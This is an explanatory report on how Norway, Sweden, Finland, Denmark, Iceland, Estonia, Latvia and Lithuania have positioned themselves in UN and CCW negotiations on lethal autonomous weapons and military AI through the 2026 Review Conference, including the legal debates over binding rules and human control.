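# Nordic and Baltic delegations on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

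## The forums and the rules under discussion

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Since 2023 they have also met at a separate series of summits on military artificial intelligence in general. Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania take part in both and vote on the subject at the United Nations in New York. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, already applies to these weapons, but states disagree about what, if anything, they should add to it.

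### What counts as a LAWS

For most of those years the states in Geneva had no common description of LAWS. On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report by consensus that describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" which can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Diplomats call this a characterization, which commits them to a little less than a definition would. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the term does not cover cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. It therefore excludes a missile that steers itself to a ship when an officer has picked both the ship and the moment,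 but includes a drone that circles over an area and strikes whatever matches its target profile.

The limits of the definition are less clear than those two examples suggest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood that December, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains the effect of removing those two words. A military weather station may feed data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording did not count the station as part of the weapon. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target and any of several launchers might fire, the "system" changes from one engagement to the next, and a sensor could count as part of it merely because it is *capable*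 of contributing. States might then have to give that sensor the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The GGE's chair told delegations that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms they understood differently. Sari doubts this, and he seems to be right based on the wording alone.

Military AI is the wider subject. It takes in software that sorts drone footage, schedules repairs or suggests targets to an officer who then makes the decision, and none of that is a LAWS. (The fit is not perfect, since nothing in the characterization requires a weapon to use AI at all.)

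### Three forums and what each can do

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties, including all eight Nordic and Baltic states. Its rules on particular weapons are in protocols. There are five so far, the newsletter writer Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞. That protocol is the usual example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it.

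The CCW can make binding law, but its parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of the 128 can block a decision by objecting. The GGE does the detailed work under the same rule and reports to the parties' annual meetings and five-yearly Review Conferences.

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, meets in New York and votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. Its resolutions do not bind states. On 29 October 2026 the committee adopted a draft calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on a LAWS instrument, with 163 votes for, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. A year earlier the General Assembly had only asked the parties to complete their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations".

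The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, cover military AI as a whole. Governments choose whether to endorse each outcome document, and a government that declines cannot stop the rest. This makes agreement easier to reach, but the documents are not legally binding. The format also lets states discuss uses of AI outside the CCW's talks on LAWS.

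### From informal meetings to a consensus report

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the GGE, which began its formal work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans stay responsible for their use, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

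The next real step came in November 2023, when the parties told the GGE to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to leave open what kind of instrument it would be. "Elements" are pieces of text that could end up in a treaty or in guidelines, so a government could work on them without conceding that it wanted either. It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it needed all three years.

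During the second session of 2024, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of talks, on the understanding that states had agreed to no part of it until they had agreed to all of it. By September 2025 a group of 42 states thought the draft was good enough to start negotiating on, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70.

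Much of that text followed what people in Geneva call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed to prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft. It most wants bans on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and on those that target people.

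### What the September 2026 report kept and lost

In den Bosch presented the finished report to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, he calls the agreed elements "a monumental result". Besides the characterization, the elements he lists affirm that IHL and its prohibitions apply, require control and human judgment, set out measures to reduce risk over the life of a weapon, and address responsibility.

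日本時事新聞 reports that states are to use LAWS under a responsible human chain of command. They are to set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and to ensure, where feasible, that someone can stop or disable the system. They should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. As in the 2019 principle on accountability, responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

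On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair deleted a whole paragraph from the draft. His explanation, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, shows how the unsettled question of legal force affected the drafting. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He found no alternative and left the matter for possible later negotiations. Switzerland said the same day that the draft was already the minimum it could work with, and urged the others not to dilute it further.

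The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats weakened the text on the last day by having several provisions removed: that systems operate predictably and reliably, that users weigh ethical considerations, and that a human review, before a strike, the military targets an AI system has identified. The meeting was closed, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each of the two powers brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

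Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with no reason to favour Washington, but other evidence supports its account. Armenia had thanked the chair on the Thursday for keeping safeguards on reliability, so these were still in the draft then. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The remaining requirement closest to predictability is a weaker one, that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

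The first tier was weakened most. A later ICRC working paper, summarised by 日本時事新聞, found that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was dropped despite broad support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report understated the progress, though it judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

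### The November 2026 mandate

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the elements. It opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, but the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. There were three proposals for the GGE's next mandate. One came from the United States and another from a group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the third came from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee dealing with LAWS.

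| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Group of seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Schialer's version had a clear majority behind it early in the week, but under the consensus rule its opponents could still force changes. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the final night. Løvold favours a treaty and is angry about the result, but his account is specific enough to be useful. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption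 that it would be a protocol, and then the same thing without the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted text on the UN disarmament office's site, the Group of Governmental Experts is now to draw up an instrument by consensus. The parties have not decided in advance what kind of instrument it will be. It is to specify the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and ways to implement those rules. The experts must also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. Their report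 must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The mandate runs for two years, compared with three for the previous one. In 2027 the GGE meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair briefs the parties' annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. The group meets for another ten days in 2028 and then submits its report to that year's annual meeting.

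The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. There has been some progress, since the parties endorsed the September elements and the experts will now write a full instrument instead of only parts of one. But the recommendation on legal force also needs consensus, so a binding protocol in 2028 would require both the United States and Russia to change their positions or at least not block it.

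### Four questions that run together

A delegation in Geneva takes a position on four questions: whether the world needs new rules on LAWS, whether those rules should be binding, whether to begin negotiating now, and in which forum. Its position on one question need not match its position on the others, so governments can't simply be sorted into those for a treaty and those against.

Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. Supporters of new rules reply that general principles leave each state to decide for itself how to apply them to a machine that picks its own targets. Austria warned the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

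A government can want a common text without wanting a treaty. The United States proposed an instrument for November but held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. The case for binding rules is that a state cannot simply drop them when they become inconvenient.

Governments that would eventually accept a treaty still disagree about when to negotiate it. Some may think the text is too thin to negotiate on, or may want the support of the major military powers first. The group of seven answered that the open points should be settled in the negotiations, and that another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. The First Committee's draft of October 2026 called for negotiations on an instrument. A state that voted for it supported negotiating within the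 CCW, but its vote did not mean that it was calling for a binding instrument.

Russia calls any venue other than the CCW counterproductive, while Løvold concludes from what happened in November that states serious about a treaty will have to go elsewhere. They could do so, as in 2013, when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so rules made without Russia and the United States would not restrict either country's weapons, even though they might well be stricter than anything the CCW could agree on.

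## The Nordic positions and who has presented them

Of the five Nordic states, Norway has come closest to openly calling for a treaty on LAWS. Sweden and Finland want rules but have not committed to binding ones. The evidence for Denmark's and Iceland's positions comes from texts they signed with other countries. All five want to address the issue within the CCW.

### Norway's case for an instrument

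William Sæter, a senior adviser at the foreign ministry, presented Norway's position to the GGE on 4 March 2024 (Norway, 2024). He said that IHL already limits how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and that the elements the GGE was drafting should make those limits clearer. Because the UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, Sæter wanted the group to word its clarifications to suit such a treaty.

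He wanted the text to be suitable for a treaty in case that was the result, but he was not asking the GGE to choose one. This makes practical sense because governments can easily put treaty language into a declaration, while turning a declaration's looser language into a treaty usually means negotiating it again.

Unlike Russia, Norway does not think existing law is enough. In a reply to the Secretary-General dated 24 May 2024, included in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), it said the GGE's discussions had shown a need for an instrument to clarify how the law applies. Norway called itself "agnostic" about the instrument's form and legal status, although it considered a CCW protocol desirable. It supported a legally binding instrument for prohibitions, which it thought had to be binding to be meaningful.

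Norway also holds that the weapons it most wants to prohibit are already unlawful, so a sceptic could ask what a second binding ban would add. Norway answers that it would make the law clearer. That is reasonable as long as governments read the existing law differently, though it won't persuade a government that prefers the ambiguity.

Norway was cautious elsewhere in its reply. It accepted that autonomous weapons raise serious ethical concerns, but thought that applying IHL properly was currently the best way to deal with them. On the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, Norway said only that the subject raises important questions for a future instrument. But it acknowledged that IHL might need some new rules as well as clarifications.

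### The seven-state papers

Norway has twice submitted a working paper with six other states, and the two papers are easy to confuse. Its partners in 2024 were Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists their paper under the GGE's March session. Sæter told the group on 4 March that the seven states had submitted it, so it dates from that day or earlier.

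According to Norway's reply, the 2024 paper separates autonomous weapons by whether a human has set their mission. The first group would operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, meaning they could set their own objectives, or change their programme or mission without human validation. The second group can identify, classify, intercept and engage targets by themselves, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned those tasks within a specific framework. A circling drone that picks its own targets belongs to the second group if a commander chose the area and the target profile.

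Norway regards every weapon outside human control as unlawful already and wants the instrument to state this explicitly. Weapons with a mission set by a human may or may not be lawful. Norway would prohibit those that

- are inherently indiscriminate or cannot tell military targets from civilians;
- have effects that users cannot anticipate, limit and control as IHL requires;
- by their nature cause unnecessary suffering; or
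- cannot comply with IHL for any other reason.

The remaining weapons would be legal but regulated. States would have to make them reliable, understandable and predictable, and limit their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their operations. Norway could imagine a separate instrument for each group if that made negotiation easier.

Norway judges human control by whether the human input is sufficient for the system to comply fully with international law. Operators must understand how the weapon works and is likely to interact with its surroundings well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. Humans must set a mission with limits in time and space, monitor the system's reliability during deployment, and approve any substantial change to the mission. They must also be able to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack for themselves. These requirements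 do not clearly include human approval of each strike. Norway says that humans must take "critical decisions over the use of force", but does not specify which decisions those are.

Norway credits the joint paper only with the division into two groups, but France's own reply to the Secretary-General gives most of the same grounds for prohibition and describes human control in almost the same words. Both governments probably drew on text they had written together.

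The earlier paper is the *Working paper* of 9 August 2022 by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. It proposed that states commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, again meaning those completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It did not specify whether the commitment should be legal or political.

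The 2022 paper details what control involves at each stage. Developers test the weapon's reliability and lawyers review it. Before an operation, commanders define the objective and the types of target, and set limits in space and time. During use, humans approve substantial changes to the mission and can switch the system off, "unless technically not feasible". Afterwards, states should be able to review what the system did, investigate credible allegations of violations and prosecute suspects where appropriate.

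Under this paper's exception for switching off, a drone that has lost its radio link to jamming and cannot receive an order to stop could still be lawful if its users had set suitable limits beforehand. Both papers would outlaw little that an army is likely to want, since commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that picks its own objectives, so most of the practical effect would come from the rules on weapons that are not banned.

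### Norway in 2025 and 2026

By the First Committee's 2025 session, Norway wanted the Review Conference to move states towards negotiating an instrument once the GGE's mandate expired. First Secretary Nina Selmer, who delivered Norway's statement on conventional weapons, called the chair's rolling text a sufficient basis for the instrument's elements. She also expressed concern about countries leaving the landmine convention.

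Andreas Løvold, the deputy permanent representative in New York, had spoken for Norway in the committee's general debate. His statement of 14 October, Norway's *UN First Committee* (2025), deals mainly with nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. It mentions emerging technologies in passing and autonomous weapons not at all, so it is evidence of his post and little else. (It gives no indication of whether he is the Løvold whose newsletter covers the CCW.)

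Norway made its most developed proposals at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, through a delegate whom the United Nations transcript does not name. It wanted the Review Conference to endorse the GGE's elements in the conference's solemn declaration and to establish a mandate to negotiate an instrument. No other Nordic delegation spoke in that morning's session.

The delegate pointed out that the 2023 mandate had asked for elements *of an instrument*, not just elements on LAWS in general, and argued that since the GGE had now produced them, the obvious next task was to write the instrument. Norway thought the talks could include extra meetings of specialists, as the CCW's negotiations on explosive remnants of war did in the early 2000s.

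Norway acknowledged that the elements contained only some of the measures needed for human control. Besides the deleted safeguards on reliability and predictability, it also wanted a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Norway considered this omission serious because the 2024 paper had used the same feature to identify weapons beyond human control. The delegate conceded that states had yet to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie". Norway nevertheless held that the text was enough to start from and that negotiators could settle the rest.

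Norway said that a binding instrument should be "an aim" of the negotiations, but that the mandate should also leave room for guidelines and other practical measures. This was a small shift from 2024, when it was agnostic about legal form. Ireland went further at the same meeting and asked directly for a new protocol. Switzerland's position was close to Norway's. Its objective was a binding instrument, and it was open to adding political commitments.

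A mixed package might keep reluctant governments in the talks, since it offers them something they can accept. The risk is that they accept only the guidelines. The November 2026 mandate gave Norway an instrument to work on, but it did not include the word "negotiate" or a commitment to binding rules.

### Sweden

Sweden used to talk about a ban more readily than it does now. In her 2020 foreign policy statement to parliament, foreign minister Ann Linde said that Sweden was "pushing for an effective international ban". The 2021 statement again gave a ban as the objective. In *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)*, Österdahl reads the two statements as much the same policy in slightly different words.

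Linde promised to seek a ban only on weapons incompatible with international law, not on all LAWS, and a Foreign Ministry working group put the same qualification in the title of its April 2021 report. The group included officials, the armed forces, research institutes, the Swedish Red Cross and the Swedish section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The armed forces told the group that giving up meaningful human control would make no military sense, because commanders need to achieve the effects they intend and no others. The group thought a ban should include a positive duty to keep human control throughout a weapon's life but should not cover research for defence or protection.

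Österdahl recounts that the working group compared a CCW protocol, a convention through the General Assembly and a convention outside the UN. It thought the most important military powers were unlikely to take part in either convention, and recommended the CCW. The group thought an effective ban had to include as many countries as possible, including those developing the weapons, though those countries would not necessarily have to help draft it. This left some room for a treaty started by other countries, but the group did not recommend one.

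In March 2024 Dario Jovic, a counsellor at the Ministry for Foreign Affairs, told the United Nations expert group in Geneva that Sweden supported the two-tier approach and that the CCW remained the appropriate forum. He regretted that the CCW's parties had not given the group the 20 meeting days it had recommended for that year.

In its reply to the Secretary-General two months later, Sweden kept the old objective of a ban as the first tier, writing that weapons that cannot comply with international law "should be expressly prohibited". For weapons in the second tier, it wrote that the form of regulation needed "further thought", with broad international support as the goal. Sweden expected that even an agreement that disappointed some delegations would be a step forward.

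In April 2025, Human Rights Watch complained that the Swedish government had kept a low profile and, unlike Norway, had not committed to working for a treaty. It wanted Sweden to support new binding rules through the General Assembly and to press for a negotiating mandate at UN consultations that May.

The criticism is accurate about the treaty, but Sweden had already told the Secretary-General why it was avoiding a process parallel to the CCW. It said the CCW talks were slow because some states lacked political will, which a parallel process would not create. It also said that an agreement without the key states would not regulate effectively, might divide governments further and could undermine IHL.

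Sweden is probably right that a new venue would not change Russian or American policy. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument on a narrower point, that the CCW's consensus rule also lets a few unwilling states stop the willing ones from binding themselves. Sweden gives good reasons for trying the CCW first, but they are less convincing as reasons for staying there indefinitely. They also do not explain why Sweden could not ask for a binding protocol within the CCW, as France and Germany did in their replies.

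Sweden's arms industry may be one reason for this caution. The 2021 report noted that Sweden is an important arms manufacturer and should keep in touch with Europe's other large producers on the subject. Österdahl thinks countries able to build LAWS are generally less willing to accept new limits on them, but she does not show that this decided Swedish policy.

Sweden puts unusual weight on national legal reviews. Its defence authorities must report any project to study, develop or acquire a weapon to the Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects, which can approve it, reject it or demand changes. The 2021 working group wanted Sweden to promote such reviews whatever happened in the LAWS talks. If every state did them well, they would catch unlawful autonomous weapons without a new treaty. But each government reviews its own weapons under its own reading of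 the law.

Sweden became more willing to negotiate after the criticism. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) counts the Nordic countries among the 42 states that called for negotiations in September 2025. Sweden therefore wants new rules and supports negotiating them in the CCW, but has not said that all of them must be legally binding.

### Finland

Finland told the Secretary-General on 23 May 2024 that it supported negotiations on principles or regulations, and that the instrument "could be either politically or legally binding". It cared more about including the widest possible group of states, among them those that develop, produce and use the weapons, and it wanted the instrument to have a real impact.

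Creutz, who works at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, wrote in May 2026 that Finland had failed to state clearly where it stood on a potential treaty. That is fair if the question calls for a yes or a no, but Finland did give a partial answer in its 2024 reply: it would accept a treaty but doesn't insist on one. Finland didn't say whether it would choose a strong treaty that attracted few military powers or a weak declaration that attracted many. Its emphasis on wide membership suggests the declaration, while its demand for real impact suggests the treaty.

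Finland and Norway both want rules to clarify IHL, but Finland added that regulation is necessary to enable the development and use of new technologies that comply with the law, and that countries must be able to build up their own defences. In Finland's view, rules should address uses that break IHL rather than particular technologies, partly so that the rules don't go out of date.

Finland would outlaw nearly the same weapons as the seven-state papers, namely systems with no human involvement and outside a responsible chain of command. For other systems, it wanted legal reviews, foreseeable behaviour and a specific, limited mission. It added in a footnote that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", so long as users have ensured compliance with IHL in some other way. This would allow a weapon to keep operating after its operators lose contact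 with it, which the 2022 paper had allowed less directly.

Finland backed the GGE as the forum for a future instrument, and so had supported negotiations more than a year before it joined the 42-state call. It thought other initiatives on military AI could be useful as long as they did not work against the GGE's objectives.

### Denmark and Iceland

The United Nations' 2024 report contains no national reply from Denmark or Iceland. Denmark co-sponsored that year's seven-state paper, so it supported separating weapons outside human control from those with a mission set by a commander. Denmark had not sponsored the paper's 2022 predecessor. Finland and Sweden had, but they did not sponsor the 2024 paper. The sponsor lists give no reasons for the change, but it probably does not reflect a disagreement about substance, since the Finnish and Swedish replies also support two tiers.

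Denmark is a member of the EU, and Iceland joined the EU's papers for the CCW meetings of 2024 and 2025. EU (2024) called the CCW the relevant international forum and expressed hope that the GGE would finish before the end of 2025. EU (2025), which Norway also joined, supported the two-tier approach and insisted on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", with humans accountable for decisions to use force. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted their *Working paper* (2025) for the November 2025 meeting on behalf of a large group that included all five Nordic states.

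These texts show that Denmark and Iceland want two-tier rules and want the CCW to produce them. Both governments also supported starting negotiations by joining the 42-state call. The texts are weak evidence of whether either would insist on binding rules, because a joint paper contains what all its sponsors could accept. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Denmark, which sponsored a detailed proposal with only six others, than for Iceland, which shares all its positions here with much larger groups.

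None of these documents names a delegate for Denmark, Finland or Iceland. No Nordic state was among the ten countries that sponsored draft articles submitted to the GGE in 2024. According to Reaching Critical Will, the sponsors included the United States, the United Kingdom and all three Baltic states.

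## The Baltic positions and who has presented them

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all want the CCW to deal with LAWS, and have sponsored a text that restates existing law without adding obligations. Estonia has argued openly that existing law is enough. Latvia and Lithuania have said less about this, so the best evidence of their views on binding rules is the text they sponsored. The 2024 United Nations report contains no national reply from any of the three.

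### Estonia

Estonia set out its position at the GGE's 2018 sessions. Idarand (2023), in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, reports that Estonia considered IHL comprehensive enough to deal with emerging technologies. That August, Estonia gave the example of cyber operations, arguing that the rules give effective guidance on them even though they did not exist when governments wrote the rules. Estonia would accept non-binding measures if states needed anything more.

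The cyber example supports only part of this. International lawyers had to write a book of guidelines, the *Tallinn Manual*, to work out how existing law applies to computer networks. So existing law can cover a new technology, but governments may still need someone to spell out how. That is a reasonable argument for a written text on LAWS, but not for making it a treaty.

Estonia said in April 2018 that no definition of lethal autonomous weapons, or agreed list of their characteristics, should settle policy in advance. It expected a definition based on particular technologies to go out of date, and preferred to ask how far humans are involved and which functions they delegate to the weapon. Of these functions, it gave the most weight to selecting and engaging targets, and much less to navigation and data processing.

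By September 2021 Estonia was proposing to count AI that supplies information about targets as part of the weapon system. This definition covers much more than a single drone or missile, and it raises the same problem with distant sensors as the 2026 characterization. A government risks little by proposing a broad definition if it expects no new obligations to follow, but under a binding protocol this one could oblige Estonia to restrict some of its own targeting software.

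In August 2018 Estonia and Finland submitted a joint working paper, *Categorizing lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which Reaching Critical Will lists with the subtitle "A technical and legal perspective to understanding LAWS". It concerns definitions and is poor evidence that the two governments agree about new law. Finland later sponsored the seven-state paper of 2022, while Estonia joined the American-led draft articles. Estonia still works with Nordic governments on some points. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Estonia, Denmark and Sweden among the ten sponsors of a 2025 GGE paper that neither Latvia nor Lithuania joined.

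Idarand credits Estonia's statements to its mission in Geneva and does not name the delegates. He worked at the Estonian foreign ministry from 1993 and joined the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a research institute in Tallinn, in 2020. His own opinions are stronger than the positions he reports, and his past work at the ministry does not make those opinions government policy. He calls a binding agreement "not only politically unrealistic but also unnecessary", and thinks the EU and NATO, whose members share values and interests, are better placed to agree on standards. He points out that many Estonian companies make military robots, loitering munitions and swarm technology, so international rules would affect Estonia's defence industry.

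### Latvia

In the First Committee's general debate on 9 October 2024, Latvia (2024) said that AI and other new technologies offer huge potential but also affect international security. It supported addressing these issues, including LAWS, within the CCW. A year later Latvia told the committee that LAWS were developing rapidly and that "meaningful human control over the use of force" was indispensable.

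Many supporters of a treaty use that phrase, and at least one government told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it was not a useful focus. Latvia's wording therefore puts it a little closer than Estonia to the states that want limits. But a government can believe both that human control is indispensable and that IHL already requires it. It is unclear from either speech whether Latvia believes IHL is sufficient or whether it would accept a binding rule.

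Jānis Kārkliņš, then Latvia's ambassador in Geneva, chaired the GGE in 2020. Because of the pandemic, the group met formally for only one week that year, in September, and agreed on no recommendations. A chair works for the whole group, so his role is not evidence of what Latvia wanted. The same applies to Pēteris Filipsons, a Latvian whom the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2024) names as the First Committee's rapporteur.

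### Lithuania

Lithuania (2025) addressed autonomous weapons in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons that October. It said that AI and autonomous weapons, used responsibly, can help states defend their people "with greater precision and restraint". It saw the problem as states that exploit technology irresponsibly and violate international law, and said the task was therefore "not to restrain innovation, but to restrain those who misuse it".

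Arms control usually limits weapons because governments cannot easily limit the people who would misuse them. Lithuania accused Russia of deliberate violence against civilians in the same speech, but did not explain what would restrain it. Lithuania looked forward to "concrete, balanced outcomes on LAWS within the CCW", but did not say whether these should be binding or whether existing law was sufficient.

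Lithuania published the speech without naming the speaker. Rytis Paulauskas, its permanent representative to the UN in New York, delivered the country's statement on nuclear weapons at the same session, according to Lithuania's mission. He also gave a joint statement on other weapons of mass destruction on 23 October.

### The draft articles

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* to the GGE in March 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them as sponsors of the 2024 version. All ten states and Czechia sponsored the 2025 version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The sponsors may have revised details between versions, but they kept the title, which describes the measures as based on international humanitarian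 law.

Under the 2023 text, states must not design autonomous weapons to

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage; or
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

States could develop only weapons whose effects users can anticipate and control well enough to meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. Developers should test these weapons rigorously and have lawyers review them. They should also consider limiting the weapons' targets, duration and area of operation, and adding features such as self-destruct mechanisms.

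Other articles cover use. A combatant who relies on a machine to select targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. What this requires may depend on how well the function should perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Urgency matters to a country preparing for a sudden attack. Commanders must not authorise an attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians. They may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon where it would be a feasible way to reduce civilian harm.

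The articles would prohibit designing a weapon to target civilians but not one to target soldiers, so they omit the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. Unlike the Nordic-sponsored papers, they also do not separately prohibit weapons that set their own objectives, though the rule about commanders' responsibility might still cover such weapons.

According to article 7, the text clarifies existing IHL and does not "create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". A state that ignored the articles would break the law only where it also broke IHL. The United States says that IHL already provides the prohibitions and regulations that apply to LAWS, and that states should set out how to apply and implement them.

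This approach has an advantage for the Baltic states because the sponsors trace the cardinal principles of IHL to customary law, which, unlike a new protocol, binds Russia whether or not it signs. But the articles would not stop Russia from interpreting that law in its own favor.

None of the Baltic states sponsored the 2025 working paper on the "human element", which Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted with seven other European countries. But all three joined a statement on the choice of forum that Sean Minehan, second secretary at the Australian mission, delivered on behalf of 21 countries in New York on 12 May 2025. In the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he said that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". He said the group had the military, technical and legal expertise,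 and the best chance of an outcome that every state could accept.

Denmark, Finland and Sweden joined the same statement, so they share the Baltic states' preference for the CCW. The three Baltic governments are the most worried about Russian lawbreaking, yet they favour a forum where Russia can block new rules. They may accept this because a treaty made elsewhere would probably leave Russia out.

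### The security argument

A Baltic government planning for war with Russia has few soldiers and little territory it can give up. If each drone needs its own trained operator, the army runs short of people, and jamming can cut the operator's link to the drone. With autonomy, a small crew could manage many drones, and the drones could keep working after the link fails. If a treaty restricted such weapons, a Baltic army would comply because its parliament, courts and allies would expect it to, but Russia might refuse to join, or join and cheat.

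Cheating would be hard to prove because, as Idarand notes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a drone chose its own target or an operator chose it remotely. If nobody can verify compliance, a rule could weaken only the side that follows it. He also warns that public hostility to autonomous weapons in democracies could give less responsible adversaries an advantage in some areas of defence technology.

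None of the three governments made this whole argument in the statements above, but they take the same view of Russia. In a joint statement that an Estonian delegate read to the UN Disarmament Commission on 7 April 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (2025) cited Russia's disregard for treaties and said they were ready to take all necessary measures to protect themselves, in line with their international obligations. They did not mention LAWS.

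They had already begun to act on this view with landmines. On 27 June 2025 all three gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland gave notice in July and Poland in August. Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for the ICDS, Théa Delval and Luca Rogers explain why the Baltic states and Finland left the Ottawa Convention when they did. A state at war cannot leave until the war ends, so the four countries left while they lawfully could. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it would suspend the treaty instead, on legal grounds that Delval and Rogers find difficult to sustain. In its notification, Estonia described the circumstances as exceptional and blamed Russia's war of aggression. The Baltic governments plan a defensive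 belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and would lay anti-personnel mines there only once fighting had begun.

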